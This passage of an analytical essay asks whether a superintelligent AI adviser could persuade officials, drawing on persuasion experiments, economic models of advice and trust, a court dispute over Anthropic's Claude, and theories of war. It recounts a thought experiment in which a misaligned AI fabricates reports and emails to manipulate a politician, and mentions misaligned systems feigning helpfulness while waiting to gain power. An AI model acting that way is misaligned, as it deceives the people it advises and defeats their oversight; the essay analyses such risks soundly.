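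Larger political experiments found that AI could get people to act, but that changing minds and prompting action were different tasks. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to enter a name and email address on a separate website. In the second of two studies, a conversation with AI made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign.

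The AI models and instructions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and neither study found a significant correlation between the two effects. Of eight strategies for getting people to act, the one built on facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions and the worst at producing signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, while a strategy that combined all the others raised it by 23.7. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it.

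This suggests that a detailed briefing from the adviser might turn an opponent of a treaty into a mild supporter who still does nothing. Legislators who already like the treaty but haven't got round to backing it may be easier to move. Even there, the evidence is thin, because signing a petition takes a few minutes and donating part of £1 is a tiny expense, while a legislator can lose their seat over a vote.

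Most of the effect on opinions also wears off. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,782 listeners from the first three experiments rate the same proposals again, a median of ten months after the conversation. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither the conversations with AI nor those with canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

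More of the effect remained in studies with shorter follow-ups. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of the original shift remained after a month. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes a much smaller experiment, in which a chatbot that argued for leniency made 47 people's moral judgements more lenient, and the change lasted up to two weeks.

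This decay matters more for decisions that take longer. If a president signs an order on the afternoon of the conversation, the order stays signed even if the persuasion wears off. But if a treaty takes two years to negotiate and ratify, people have to stay persuaded throughout, or the adviser has to keep talking to them.

### Is there a ceiling on persuasion?

The simplest way to extrapolate to superintelligence is to extend the trend across existing models. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that ten times as much computation in a model's initial training would add about 1.6 points to its effect, and a hundred times as much about 3.2. Differences in later training mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o, apparently the same size, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training they had tested would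 shift opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 among people who began by disagreeing.

A persuader with these numbers would be better than any in the table above, but many people would still resist it. The numbers are weak evidence about superintelligence, because a superintelligence would differ from a 2025 model in more than training compute. It might find arguments that no human or AI has yet thought of, and nobody has measured how persuasive those would be.

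Making more claims will probably not make AI much more persuasive. Going from about 12 claims per conversation to about 37 added roughly four points, and if the pattern continued, tripling the number again might add another four. But the AI's replies already came to about 1,900 words per conversation, which take eight minutes to read at 240 words a minute, a common estimate of adult reading speed. The conversations lasted 14 minutes, and people also needed time to think and type. Three times as much text would take 24 minutes to read. To do much better in the same time, a superintelligence would have to choose better claims.

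The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, who studies how people decide whom to trust, gave a more general argument for a ceiling on persuasion in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours. Communication can only evolve if listeners benefit from it on average, because otherwise they would evolve to ignore it. Humans therefore developed ways of checking what they hear, such as asking whether it is plausible, well argued and from a reliable source. Mercier calls this "open vigilance". On his account, people reject true information more often than they accept false information, and attempts at mass persuasion mostly fail.

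The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that on this model persuasiveness peaks not far above the level of the most charismatic people alive today. Mercier agreed and added that the main obstacle is getting people's attention. He said an AI might write a more convincing book than any human author, but hardly anyone would read it, and those who did would probably have strong views already. He also said he knew much less about AI than about misinformation.

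The later experiments partly support Mercier's account. He said that good arguments do change people's minds, and AI was most persuasive when it used evidence. He also expected a clever persuader to do better in conversation than in print, and the 2025 study found that a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a short written message. But listeners failed to notice false claims, which fits poorly with his view that people are good at checking what they hear. They may have had no reason to check, since nothing depended on their answers.

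Mercier's point about attention is good evidence that an AI couldn't sway whole populations, but much weaker evidence that the adviser couldn't persuade a minister. A minister who has asked for advice on a treaty is already paying attention. If the adviser can also answer every objection the minister raises, it meets the conditions under which Mercier thinks persuasion succeeds.

Another argument for a ceiling on persuasion is that no one seems to persuade reliably across settings. The best chess players beat almost everyone, year after year. If persuasion rewarded skill as chess does, someone should have won power repeatedly in very different places. But famous leaders usually rise once or twice, in one country, and it is hard to separate their talent from the luck of being there at the right time.

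The experiments give a rough measure of how much skill adds to persuasion. A random member of the public moved people by 4.7 points, and an elite debater with weeks of preparation and coaching moved them by 9.7, a small gain for that much talent and training. The AI at full speed moved them about four points more than the elite debaters did, so the best humans were clearly not at the limit of persuasion, even in a short text conversation with a stranger.

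The historical record is also less informative than it looks, since human persuaders may have lacked repeated successes because they got so few attempts. A politician has one career, one reputation and limited time. An AI adviser could talk to every member of a legislature at once, keep trying for years and wait for a crisis that makes people more receptive.

A slight advantage in persuasion is very useful when any few converts will do, but it helps much less when one person can block the policy. Many people who expect AI to be politically powerful think a slight advantage would be enough, so they consider the argument over a ceiling beside the point. Imagine that a treaty is three votes short in a legislature and ten opponents are willing to talk. If the adviser has a 48% chance of winning over each one independently, it has a 93% chance of getting at least three votes. A human persuader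 with a 24% to 34% chance would succeed between 44% and 72% of the time. But if three particular opponents must all agree because each has a veto, the adviser's chance drops to 11%. Real legislators are neither independent nor much like survey volunteers, but the contrast would remain.

Repeated contact might make up for the decay. Suppose that the adviser speaks to a minister once a month, that each conversation adds e points, and that a share r of the total effect survives until the next one. The effect just after each conversation then climbs towards

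e / (1 − r)

With e at 10 points and r at 40%, close to what the 2025 study found after a month, the effect would level off at about 17 points after each conversation and fall to about 7 before the next. Monthly conversations would maintain some of the effect but wouldn't make it very large. More frequent conversations might have a larger effect, but the formula assumes that the tenth is as effective as the first, and the adviser may have used its best arguments by then. No one has tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up in this way.

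Familiarity could also make an AI more persuasive. *Tailored to you* (2026) found that over several sessions with a chatbot, people came to see it as more competent and useful and to feel closer to it.

The essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that an AI could persuade people by first earning their trust. In its example, a busy politician once dismissed an AI's concerns about an infrastructure bill, and the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Now the AI falsely reports that a longtime aide is secretly working against the politician. Over the next month, a think-tank report, a flood of constituents' emails and a remark by the chief of staff all seem to confirm it, though much of this evidence traces back to the same AI. The politician believes the accusation because the AI has usually been right and ignoring it has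 been expensive. According to the essay, an AI probably couldn't convince anyone that 1 + 1 = 3, but most people could be led to believe things that are "slightly crazy".

This is a thought experiment about a misaligned AI, and an honest adviser could not use most of that AI's methods. The adviser could not invent the report or write the emails, and it would have to show the politician the best evidence on the other side, but it would still have its record of being right.

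Experiments suggest that people may trust an AI adviser before it has such a record. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered reasoning questions, discussed some of them with an adviser and then answered again. In one experiment, they followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. When people learned the correct answer after each question, they came to rely on a helpful AI 67% of the time and an unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, an AI that was always wrong still persuaded them 48% of the time, and one that was always right did no better. Officials rarely find out quickly whether advice on a treaty was correct, so it is unclear whether they can learn to trust the right adviser.

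### Would it work on officials?

These experiments tested students, paid online volunteers and other members of the public, who were talking to strangers and had nothing at stake in their answers. A finance minister may not respond the same way. Some of the differences would make a minister harder to persuade, and a few might make it easier.

A head of government might spare fourteen minutes to discuss one important decision, but makes many, and often reads a memo instead of having a conversation. Judging by the 2025 study, a short written message would shift a political opinion about a third less than a conversation would. When the official has simply got a fact wrong, the message might work almost as well, since a single tailored message was about as effective as a dialogue in the experiments on conspiracy theories.

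Staff often stand between a leader and an adviser. A chief of staff who cuts 2,000 words to half a page removes most of the claims that made the AI persuasive, and the slowed AI in the comparison with experts did no better than a good human. But the staff may have an hour to question the adviser and check its claims. That is an opportunity for an honest adviser, because a trusted aide who has checked the claims can pass on the conclusion in a sentence.

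That aide may also compete with the AI for influence. Hackenburg and colleagues note that their human persuaders were strangers to the listeners, and that AI might not outperform people the audience already knows and trusts. Their study didn't test AI against anyone like a minister's adviser of twenty years.

Rival AI systems are a bigger difficulty. Listeners in the persuasion experiments heard from one side, while a minister considering a treaty would hear from industry groups, foreign governments and political opponents, each with an AI that could produce claims as quickly as the adviser. If the rivals are equally capable, volume gives none of them an advantage, and the adviser would have one only if the truth is easier to argue for. Jones and colleagues found limited evidence that it is. AI was more persuasive when arguing for correct answers, but only among people who were already very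 confident in their own answers. The adviser would still have an advantage if it were much more intelligent than its rivals, but the argument does not guarantee that it would be.

Officials also know that people are trying to persuade them. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, briefly warned some of their 3,208 American participants before a political conversation with AI that developers and users can instruct AI to persuade, and that its information may be selective. The warning cut the AI's effect on participants' views by about half, without significantly reducing their trust in AI generally. Also telling participants which side the AI would argue for made no clear further difference.

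*Just the Facts*, by contrast, found that telling people the AI would try to change their minds did not weaken its effect on conspiracy beliefs. Orchinik and Rand, who studied political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides, suggest that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs. An honest adviser would presumably be open about its aims, and a leader's political opponents would warn the leader even if it weren't. If those warnings worked as they did on survey participants, a 13-point effect on a contested policy would shrink to six or seven points, roughly what the professional canvassers achieved with listeners who had not been warned. Warnings might do little to weaken the adviser's corrections of plain factual errors.

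The effect of public commitments is harder to assess because none of these experiments tested it. A survey participant can move a slider from 30 to 60 in private and never have to explain why. A president who promised voters to oppose a treaty would have to explain a reversal to them, the party and reporters, and may have good reasons to keep the promise even after they stop believing the argument for it.

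The adviser would probably do best on subjects where officials know little and have promised nothing. In the comparison with expert humans, AI's lead was 7.0 points among listeners who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. Probes to other stars are one such subject, since few presidents have campaigned on them and hardly any have a long-trusted aide who specialises in them. On taxes, immigration or a war already under way, the adviser would face a better-informed official, many rivals and a public record of the official's past statements.

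## Would officials consult the adviser and trust it?

An adviser can persuade only people who listen to it, and officials choose whom they listen to. Experiments on AI persuasion mostly don't test whether people would choose to listen, because the participants have already agreed to the conversation. A president can refuse to talk to the adviser, end the conversation early, or consult a different system.

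### How officials choose advisers

Some of the obstacles are administrative, including the procurement rules and privacy concerns that MacAskill and Moorhouse mention. A defence minister could have an excellent adviser on her phone but no lawful way to show it the classified file she needs advice about. Secure systems would solve much of this, and early work could make them available sooner.

Politicians already consult AI informally. In March 2025 *New Scientist* published ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, who had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. That August Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said he quite often asked AI services for a second opinion. One AI researcher objected that Swedes "didn't vote for ChatGPT". Armed forces use AI for more serious work. The US military has confirmed using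 it in the Iran conflict, but says humans make the final decisions (Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*).

These cases suggest that officials will get used to AI advisers, but they are weak evidence that officials will accept advice they don't want. Developers could build an adviser that confirms its user's views or one that prompts the user to question them. Officials who pick human advisers for loyalty and ideological conformity will probably pick AI the same way, and they would then choose a more agreeable system over the adviser described in the "just persuade them" argument.

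Leaders may also become more stubborn as AI gets better at arguing. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to deepfakes. Now that people know AI can fake realistic images and recordings, they can doubt any that come from a source they don't recognise. A minister could treat a brilliant argument from an unfamiliar system in the same way. Propaganda could therefore do harm without changing anyone's mind, by making officials ignore AI advice that would have helped them.

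### Why a convincing argument proves little

This stubbornness is partly reasonable. Shulman gave Wiblin the example of an official who asks ChatGPT, an OpenAI product, how to regulate Google or OpenAI. ChatGPT recommends rules that are very favourable to OpenAI. The recommendation may be correct, but a system built to protect OpenAI's profits would give the same advice as an honest system that had found light rules to be best. Asking for reasons helps only a little, since a very capable system could find impressive reasons for strict or light rules.

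A leader faces the same difficulty with a misaligned system that is waiting for a chance to gain power, or with one that secretly favours another party. Either would have good reason to be as helpful and accurate as an aligned adviser most of the time.

Greater persuasive power makes an adviser harder to trust. Suppose a minister thinks a policy is as likely to be good as bad, and a human adviser will argue for it either way. The adviser convinces the minister 80% of the time if the policy is good and 20% of the time if it is bad. A minister who is convinced should then be 80% confident in the policy. A superhuman persuader might succeed 99% of the time with a good policy and 95% of the time with a bad one. The minister would almost certainly be convinced, but should be only 51% confident in the policy, up from 50% before the conversation.

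An honest adviser would not argue for a bad policy, but that helps only if the minister knows the adviser is honest. In an invented example, a minister who is 90% sure of the adviser's honesty should leave a conversation about 91% confident in the policy, while one who is 50% sure should leave the same conversation about 68% confident. An adviser can't overcome distrust by arguing well if the minister can't check the argument, because what the minister learns from finding it convincing depends almost entirely on how much they already trusted the adviser.

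Economists have a standard model of this problem, from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). A speaker knows the truth, and a listener makes the decision. The speaker faces no direct penalty for lying, and the listener can't check what the speaker says. The speaker wants a somewhat different decision from the one that would be best for the listener, and the listener knows how different. Crawford and Sobel showed that the further apart the speaker's and listener's interests are, the less the speaker can convey.

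For example, suppose an official must set the strictness of AI rules on a scale from 0 to 100, and every level is equally likely to be best for the public. A company's chatbot can work out the best level, but its goal is rules 10 points laxer. If the official took the chatbot's word, the chatbot would report 60 when the best level was 70. The official would learn to add 10, the chatbot would start reporting 50, and its exact numbers would soon carry no information.

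A vaguer message can still be believable. Suppose the chatbot says only whether the best level is above or below 70, and the official picks the middle of that range, which is 85 or 35. When the best level is exactly 70, the chatbot prefers 60, which is halfway between 35 and 85, so either message suits it equally. It prefers 85 to 35 when the best level is above 70 and 35 to 85 when it is below, so it has no reason to lie. The official learns something, but far less than the chatbot could have told them.

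If the harm from a mistake grows with the square of its size, the largest number of ranges N that the chatbot can believably tell apart is the largest whole number for which

2N(N − 1)b < 1

where b is the gap between what the two sides want, as a fraction of the scale.

| Gap (points out of 100) | Ranges the chatbot can tell apart |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7 |
| 5 | 3 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 25 or more | 1, so the official learns nothing |

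The adviser in this model already knows the truth perfectly, so making it more intelligent would not help. The official's problem is that the adviser may want something different. An aligned adviser might have no gap between its goals and the official's, but an official who suspected a gap of 25 points would still ignore the advice.

Credible communication is harder in the model than in real life in one respect, because real officials can check some of what they hear and punish advisers they catch lying. The result therefore applies less to an adviser that backs its claims with evidence the official can verify. But the model also assumes that the listener knows exactly how far the speaker's interests differ from their own, while an official consulting an AI would have to guess.

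The model also gives officials a reason to choose advisers for loyalty. Officials who do this often miss out on better advice, but a president can believe more of what an adviser says if they both want the same things. A loyal adviser who knows less may therefore be more useful than an expert whose motives are unclear. With human advisers, leaders often have to trade expertise against loyalty. An AI adviser could in principle offer both, if the leader could confirm that it was loyal.

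### The Anthropic ruling

A US legal dispute shows how a government can come to distrust an AI system because of the company behind it. Anthropic's contract terms barred the use of its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. The Department of War (the Pentagon) wanted Anthropic to relax those terms, and the company refused. In March 2026 the department formally designated Anthropic's products a supply-chain risk. It then cancelled its contracts with the company and began removing Claude from its systems, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

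On 25 September the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). They found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that continuing to rely on Claude was a national-security risk. In effect, the majority accepted that a developer's influence over its own model can be a security risk.

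Anthropic argued that the law was meant for hostile states and other bad actors. The majority held that what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as quoted in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in the case. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

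Some of the distrust had little to do with these particular restrictions. At the May hearing, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, suggested that the main issue was trust and spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines" (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). Judge Neomi Rao, who later joined the majority, called the technology "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Axios pointed out that other companies' models are opaque too. Rao's objection would also apply to an aligned adviser unless someone could see how it worked.

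The ruling may not last. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In a California case, Judge Rita Lin had ruled in August that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation. She found that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising it, and had no articulable basis for believing that the company would sabotage its model.

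If Lin is right, the dispute is less evidence of whether officials trust AI than of how they treat companies that defy them. That would still be bad for the adviser, because a government could shut it out over a quarrel with its maker. The dispute was also about what the military could use Claude for, and a leader might accept advice from a system that a general would not want in a weapon. But an adviser with some concern for the public good would also have limits that its maker built in and the government did not choose, which is what bothered the department about Claude. A government with several suppliers could pick the most obedient system, which would also be the least likely to tell a president that a favourite policy was wrong.

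A government might still put up with a lot it disliked in an adviser that was much more useful than its competitors. Anthropic pointed out that the department had required the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while barring other contractors from using it.

### How an adviser could earn trust

Shulman's main answer is that leaders could rely on systems that their own allies had built or audited. He imagined Grok, the AI system from Elon Musk's company, telling conservatives who were suspicious of vaccines that anti-vaccine views were leading to conservative deaths and lost votes. They might believe Grok even if they would dismiss the same claim from a system they associated with their opponents. This fits Crawford and Sobel's result that a listener can believe more from a speaker with similar interests.

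Shulman hoped that the president's allies could audit an AI adviser using interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. They would find out what the system treats as true and compare that with what it says. An AI adviser could then be easier to check than a human one, because a president can't inspect a chief of staff's thoughts. Researchers can't yet do this kind of audit reliably on the most capable systems. An audit by the president's allies would also do little to reassure the opposition, which would want its own auditors. Shulman accepted that bystanders without technical skill might remain "epistemically helpless" when a dishonest system claimed to have passed the same tests.

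More people can judge a public forecasting record for themselves. An adviser needn't wait years to build one. Shulman noted that testers can ask a model trained only on text up to 2021 what happened in 2022. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that trust earned on questions with clear answers could carry over to more controversial ones. They also point to Community Notes, the system that adds context to misleading posts on X. They think AI fact-checkers could gain trust as it has, by building a record and letting users vote on what they produce.

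An adviser's track record has to be long to prove much. An adviser that gave bad advice 1% of the time would still have about a 60% chance of getting through 50 decisions without a mistake. Officials would need to see about 300 decisions without a mistake to be 95% confident that its error rate was below 1%, and few leaders make 300 comparable decisions about war or treaties. Forecasts are much more plentiful, so they can show that a system is competent and not crudely biased. But they can't rule out selective dishonesty, because an adviser could be accurate about harvests and elections and still slant its advice on a law that threatened its maker.

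Agreement among rival systems is harder to fake. If three systems are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and their mistakes are independent, they will be right about 98% of the time when all three agree. But if they learned from the same text and make the same mistakes, they will be right only 80% of the time when they agree, the same as one system alone.

What the rivals want also matters. In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) extended Crawford and Sobel's model to two advisers and found that a second adviser never helps if it is biased in the same direction as the first, and always helps if it is biased in the opposite direction. If OpenAI's and Google's chatbots both recommended light rules for AI companies, the official would learn little, however fiercely the companies compete. If an American system and a Chinese one recommended the same terms for an agreement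 on interstellar probes, both governments would have much better reason to listen.

Defenders of the "just persuade them" argument can also say that this standard is too high. Ministers already rely on epidemiologists, generals and economists whose work they can't check. Many of these experts have biases, such as exaggerating threats in their own field, and politicians sometimes trust them too much or too little, but governments still get a lot of useful advice from them. An AI adviser may only have to be as trustworthy as a good general, and that seems right for most decisions.

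The comparison with human experts is weaker for an adviser that does more of the leader's thinking. A minister who hears a general's case for a new weapon can ask what the general stands to gain, and can hear objections directly from the finance ministry. If one AI system presents the case, summarises the objections and drafts the minister's questions, the minister has fewer chances to notice a bias. Many officials may also use copies of the same system, so a flaw could mislead all of them at once, while a biased general misleads one government. Human experts are also a limited precedent, because governments often ignore them.

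### Choosing agreeable AI

Even if leaders could identify an honest adviser, they might not want one. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that users in a competitive market will prefer honest and reliable AI, so developers will have reason to build it. Shulman thought the evidence was mixed. Hardly anyone would pay for a service that openly promised to lie, and even the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* took its name from the Russian word for truth. But when people can choose their news, many prefer outlets that flatter their side.

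Shulman worried that people would find a respectable excuse to choose AI in the same way. A believer could decide that their religion or politics is certainly true, notice that "honest" AI tends to weaken people's commitment to it, and ask for an AI that would help them keep their good values. The system would reason normally about whether a tap worked but strangely about anything related to the creed. Early on, it might stop its user from thinking about how it had been set up.

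Wiblin was more hopeful, because most people he knew would hate to seal themselves off from contrary information, and many don't care much about politics or religion. But senior politicians do care a great deal about politics, and many owe their careers to a party that expects them to agree with it.

The danger is greatest where a regime chooses the AI for everyone, including its own future leaders. Shulman imagined a ruling party that scored officials on loyalty and used AI to raise the scores. Officials who sincerely believed the party line would score best, so over time the party would promote people misled by its own propaganda. He contrasted this with Mikhail Gorbachev, who rose to the top of the Soviet system while thinking much of it was terrible. An honest adviser could do little for leaders who had used AI to make themselves unable to accept its advice. Shulman suggested that research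 on this kind of self-deception might at least warn such regimes against it, and that companies could refuse to supply the AI, though a regime could still use freely available models.

### When capable advisers disagree

A more open-minded leader may have the opposite problem of too many advisers. The president's own system might recommend the agreement on interstellar probes, while an equally capable system at the defence ministry warns that a rival power will cheat. Each can answer the other's arguments indefinitely. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the speed and complexity of an intelligence explosion to make such conflicts hard for human decision-makers to judge, even when much of the advice is accurate.

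The president could ask the two systems to find the narrowest factual question on which they disagree, such as whether telescopes could detect a secret launch, and to propose a test that both would accept. Such tests should settle many factual disputes, at least when there is time to run them. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to point out subtle manipulation in arguments, including those made by other AI systems.

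It will settle fewer disputes about how much risk to accept or what a foreign leader will do in five years. If the president can't follow the arguments on such a question, the obvious fallback is to ask who built each system and whose side they are on. The president might also put the decision off, so a rival that wants to stop the agreement may only need to keep the president unsure, while an adviser that wants it signed has to win the argument.

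## Would a leader who believed the advice act on it?

Suppose the president trusts the adviser and agrees that a race to send probes to other stars would probably end badly. She may still refuse to sign the agreement because she would lose too much by signing, or she may sign it and the legislature may reject it. The "just persuade them" argument assumes that neither will happen.

### Four kinds of reluctance

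Officials resist good advice because of ignorance, distrust, conflicting interests or lack of power. If the president knew everything the adviser knows, she would no longer be ignorant, and her distrust wouldn't matter because she wouldn't have to take anyone's word for anything. But any donors who would have abandoned her for signing would still do so, and a hostile legislature would still oppose her.

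In practice the adviser has to tell the president things, and if she distrusts it, she will discount what it tells her. Information therefore directly removes only ignorance, though it can help indirectly with other obstacles. Evidence that she can check may reduce her distrust. A forecast may show that the policy is in her interest after all, as in Shulman's appeals to re-election during the COVID-19 pandemic, and a careful count of votes may show which legislators to court. But if the policy is not in her interest, or too few legislators are open to an offer, the adviser can only tell her so.

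Conflicting interests are also easy to mistake for ignorance. A minister who rejects a policy because his donors oppose it usually won't say so. He may call for more research because that sounds better, and an adviser that took him at his word would keep supplying studies while he kept finding gaps in them. The adviser could instead ask him in advance what evidence would change his mind, then see whether he stuck to his answer.

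### When is belief enough?

A small model shows when a change of belief leads to action. A leader thinks a danger is real with probability p. Acting gains the leader b if the danger is real and nothing if it isn't, and it costs the leader c either way. Acting is worthwhile for the leader when pb is greater than c, which means when

p > c / b

If b is 10 and c is 3, any belief above 0.3 is enough for the leader to act. If c is 12, the belief would have to be above 1.2, which no probability can be, so the leader could be certain of the danger and still not act.

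Even where persuasion can work, its effect depends on how convinced the leader already is. If a leader will act once their credence passes 0.3, raising it from 0.25 to 0.35 changes the decision, but raising it from 0.4 to 0.9 does not, because the leader was already going to act.

Both b and c measure what matters to the leader, which may be very different from what matters to the country. A treaty could save millions of lives and be worth only 10 to a president who will have left office by then. Most politicians care about the public to some extent, though, and the adviser might get them to care more. Suppose the treaty is worth 100 to the public, and the president's b of 10 consists of 5 from personal credit and 5 from giving the public's gain a weight of 5%. If c is 12, the president wouldn't act even if certain that the advice was right. But if the adviser could raise that weight to 10%,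 b would rise to 15, and the president would act on any belief above 0.8. Moral argument can therefore work in cases where factual argument can't, though nobody knows how much it would move a politician whose job is at stake.

The president may also be wrong about b or c. If she expects to lose 12 by signing but would actually lose 4, she is mistaken about her own interests, and the adviser can correct her.

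### How often can evidence move a rational leader?

Some leaders would act if the evidence were strong enough. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) works out how often a persuader can sway such a person, assuming the person updates beliefs correctly and knows what the persuader wants.

Their example is a prosecutor who wants every defendant convicted and a judge who convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses which tests to run and must report the results honestly. If the tests always revealed the truth, the judge would convict 30% of defendants. But the prosecutor can get more convictions with a test that incriminates all guilty defendants and three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, the test incriminates 30 guilty people and 30 innocent ones. The judge knows exactly how the test works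 and that an incriminated defendant is as likely to be guilty as innocent, so she convicts all 60.

The prosecutor can't get beyond 60%, because a rational person's beliefs have to average out to where they started. Any evidence that could raise the judge's suspicion would have lowered it if it had come out the other way.

The same limit applies to a leader who starts at 0.3 and acts at 0.6 or above. Let q be the share of cases in which the leader ends up willing to act. In those cases the leader's belief is at least 0.6, and in the others it can't be lower than zero, so

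0.6q ≤ 0.3, and therefore q ≤ 0.5

No way of gathering and presenting evidence can make this leader act more than half the time. The table shows how that maximum changes with what the leader gives up by acting, for a leader who initially thinks the danger has a 0.3 probability of being real and gains 10 by acting if it is.

| Cost of acting | Belief needed | Most often that evidence can make the leader act | How often the leader acts if the adviser reveals the truth |
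|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3 | 100% | 30% |
| 6 | 0.6 | 50% | 30% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 33% | 30% |
| 12 | none is enough | 0% | 0% |

(As in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, a leader who is exactly on the threshold acts.)

The last column makes the result look much less discouraging for the "just persuade them" argument. When the cost is 6, the adviser reaches the 50% ceiling only by raising false alarms. An honest adviser that wanted action only against real dangers would tell the truth, and the leader would act in exactly the 30% of cases where the danger is real. As long as acting against a real danger is worth the cost to the leader, the ceiling limits only a manipulative adviser.

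The leader's higher threshold for acting becomes a problem when nobody can find out the truth. Suppose the best possible investigation puts the chance of disaster at 50% half the time and at 10% the other half. Acting might be worthwhile for the public above 20%, while the leader, who would take the blame for a false alarm, needs 60%. No honest report will get this leader to act, even though half of the reports would justify acting for the public's sake. Many decisions about pandemics, wars and new technologies are like this, because a government has to pay for protection long before anyone knows whether it was necessary.

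Kamenica and Gentzkow also assume that the persuader and the listener start with the same beliefs, but a superintelligence would often know much more. By the leader's estimate, the method persuades half the time, but an adviser that was already 90% sure of the danger could expect it to succeed about 93% of the time. So the ceiling doesn't mean that half of all true warnings will fail.

Kamenica and Gentzkow's other assumptions are that the listener knows how the persuader gathers evidence, and that the persuader cannot hide or distort the results, offer payments, or make threats. Having to report honestly helps the persuader, because a rational listener believes more of what such a persuader reports. They proved that a persuader free to lie or stay silent, as in Crawford and Sobel's model, could do no better.

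To exceed the ceiling, the adviser would have to exploit errors in the leader's reasoning, conceal how it chose its evidence, or change what the leader stands to gain and lose. Exploiting errors would probably work. Listeners in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues rarely noticed false claims, so they were not perfectly rational judges. But the first two methods are manipulation, so an honest adviser would have to use the third, which can be very effective. Reducing what the leader stands to lose from 6 to 4 raises the ceiling from 50% to 75%.

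### Rivals who agree on the facts

The agreement on interstellar probes needs at least two presidents, and each one's best choice depends on what the other will do. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that their results do not extend easily to such cases if the persuader can send each listener private messages. Research on why countries go to war is a better guide here.

War is costly, so two rivals would both be better off agreeing to its likely outcome without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why sensible leaders sometimes fail to do this, and found two convincing explanations. (A third is that some stakes can't be divided. Fearon thought this less important, and Powell (2006) later argued that such cases are really commitment problems, the second of Fearon's two explanations.)

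One explanation is that each side has secrets about its strength and an incentive to exaggerate it. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders refused to compromise because they thought Japan was too weak to dare attack. Japan had much better intelligence and knew that its own army had improved. It could not convince the Russians by announcing this, and explaining how it planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work. An adviser that both governments trusted might have examined the secrets of both and reported only the odds of each side winning. Wars of this kind are among the best prospects for the "just persuade them" argument, since better information from a credible source might well prevent them.

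The other explanation is the commitment problem, in which the rivals agree about everything but can't rely on each other to keep a deal. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefers peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can believably promise not to shoot. The threat of retaliation doesn't help, because the victim may not survive to carry it out.

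Commitment problems also arise when one country is gaining on another. In a simplified version of Fearon's model, two countries share something worth 10 points a year for ten years. This year they are equally likely to win a war over it, but from next year the rising country would win nine times out of ten. The winner takes everything from then on, and fighting costs each side 10 points. An even split would give each country 50 points over the ten years, while fighting now would give each an average of 40, so both would prefer the split.

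But the rising country has no reason to keep to the split next year. By then the declining country could expect to win only 9 points by fighting and would lose 10 in the process, so it would have to accept whatever it was offered. To prevent a war, the rising country can at most give up its whole share this year, which would bring the declining country's total to 10 points. The declining country expects 40 from fighting, so it attacks.

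Neither leader in this story has made a mistake. If the declining country had not noticed how fast its rival was catching up, honest advice would have made war more likely. Fearon points out that such a war happens partly because the two sides agree about who is getting stronger.

Fearon offers two suggestive historical examples. German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian military power, and a Russian promise of restraint in the Balkans would have been impossible to enforce. Fearon thinks this fear made Germany more willing to risk war, but doubts that it was enough to cause the war. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands, largely because the Finns did not trust Stalin to stop there, and the two countries then fought a war that both wanted to avoid.

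*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to a race for superintelligence. It argues that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk that one state will attack before another can finish building it. If so, commitment problems could be worst just as the adviser arrives.

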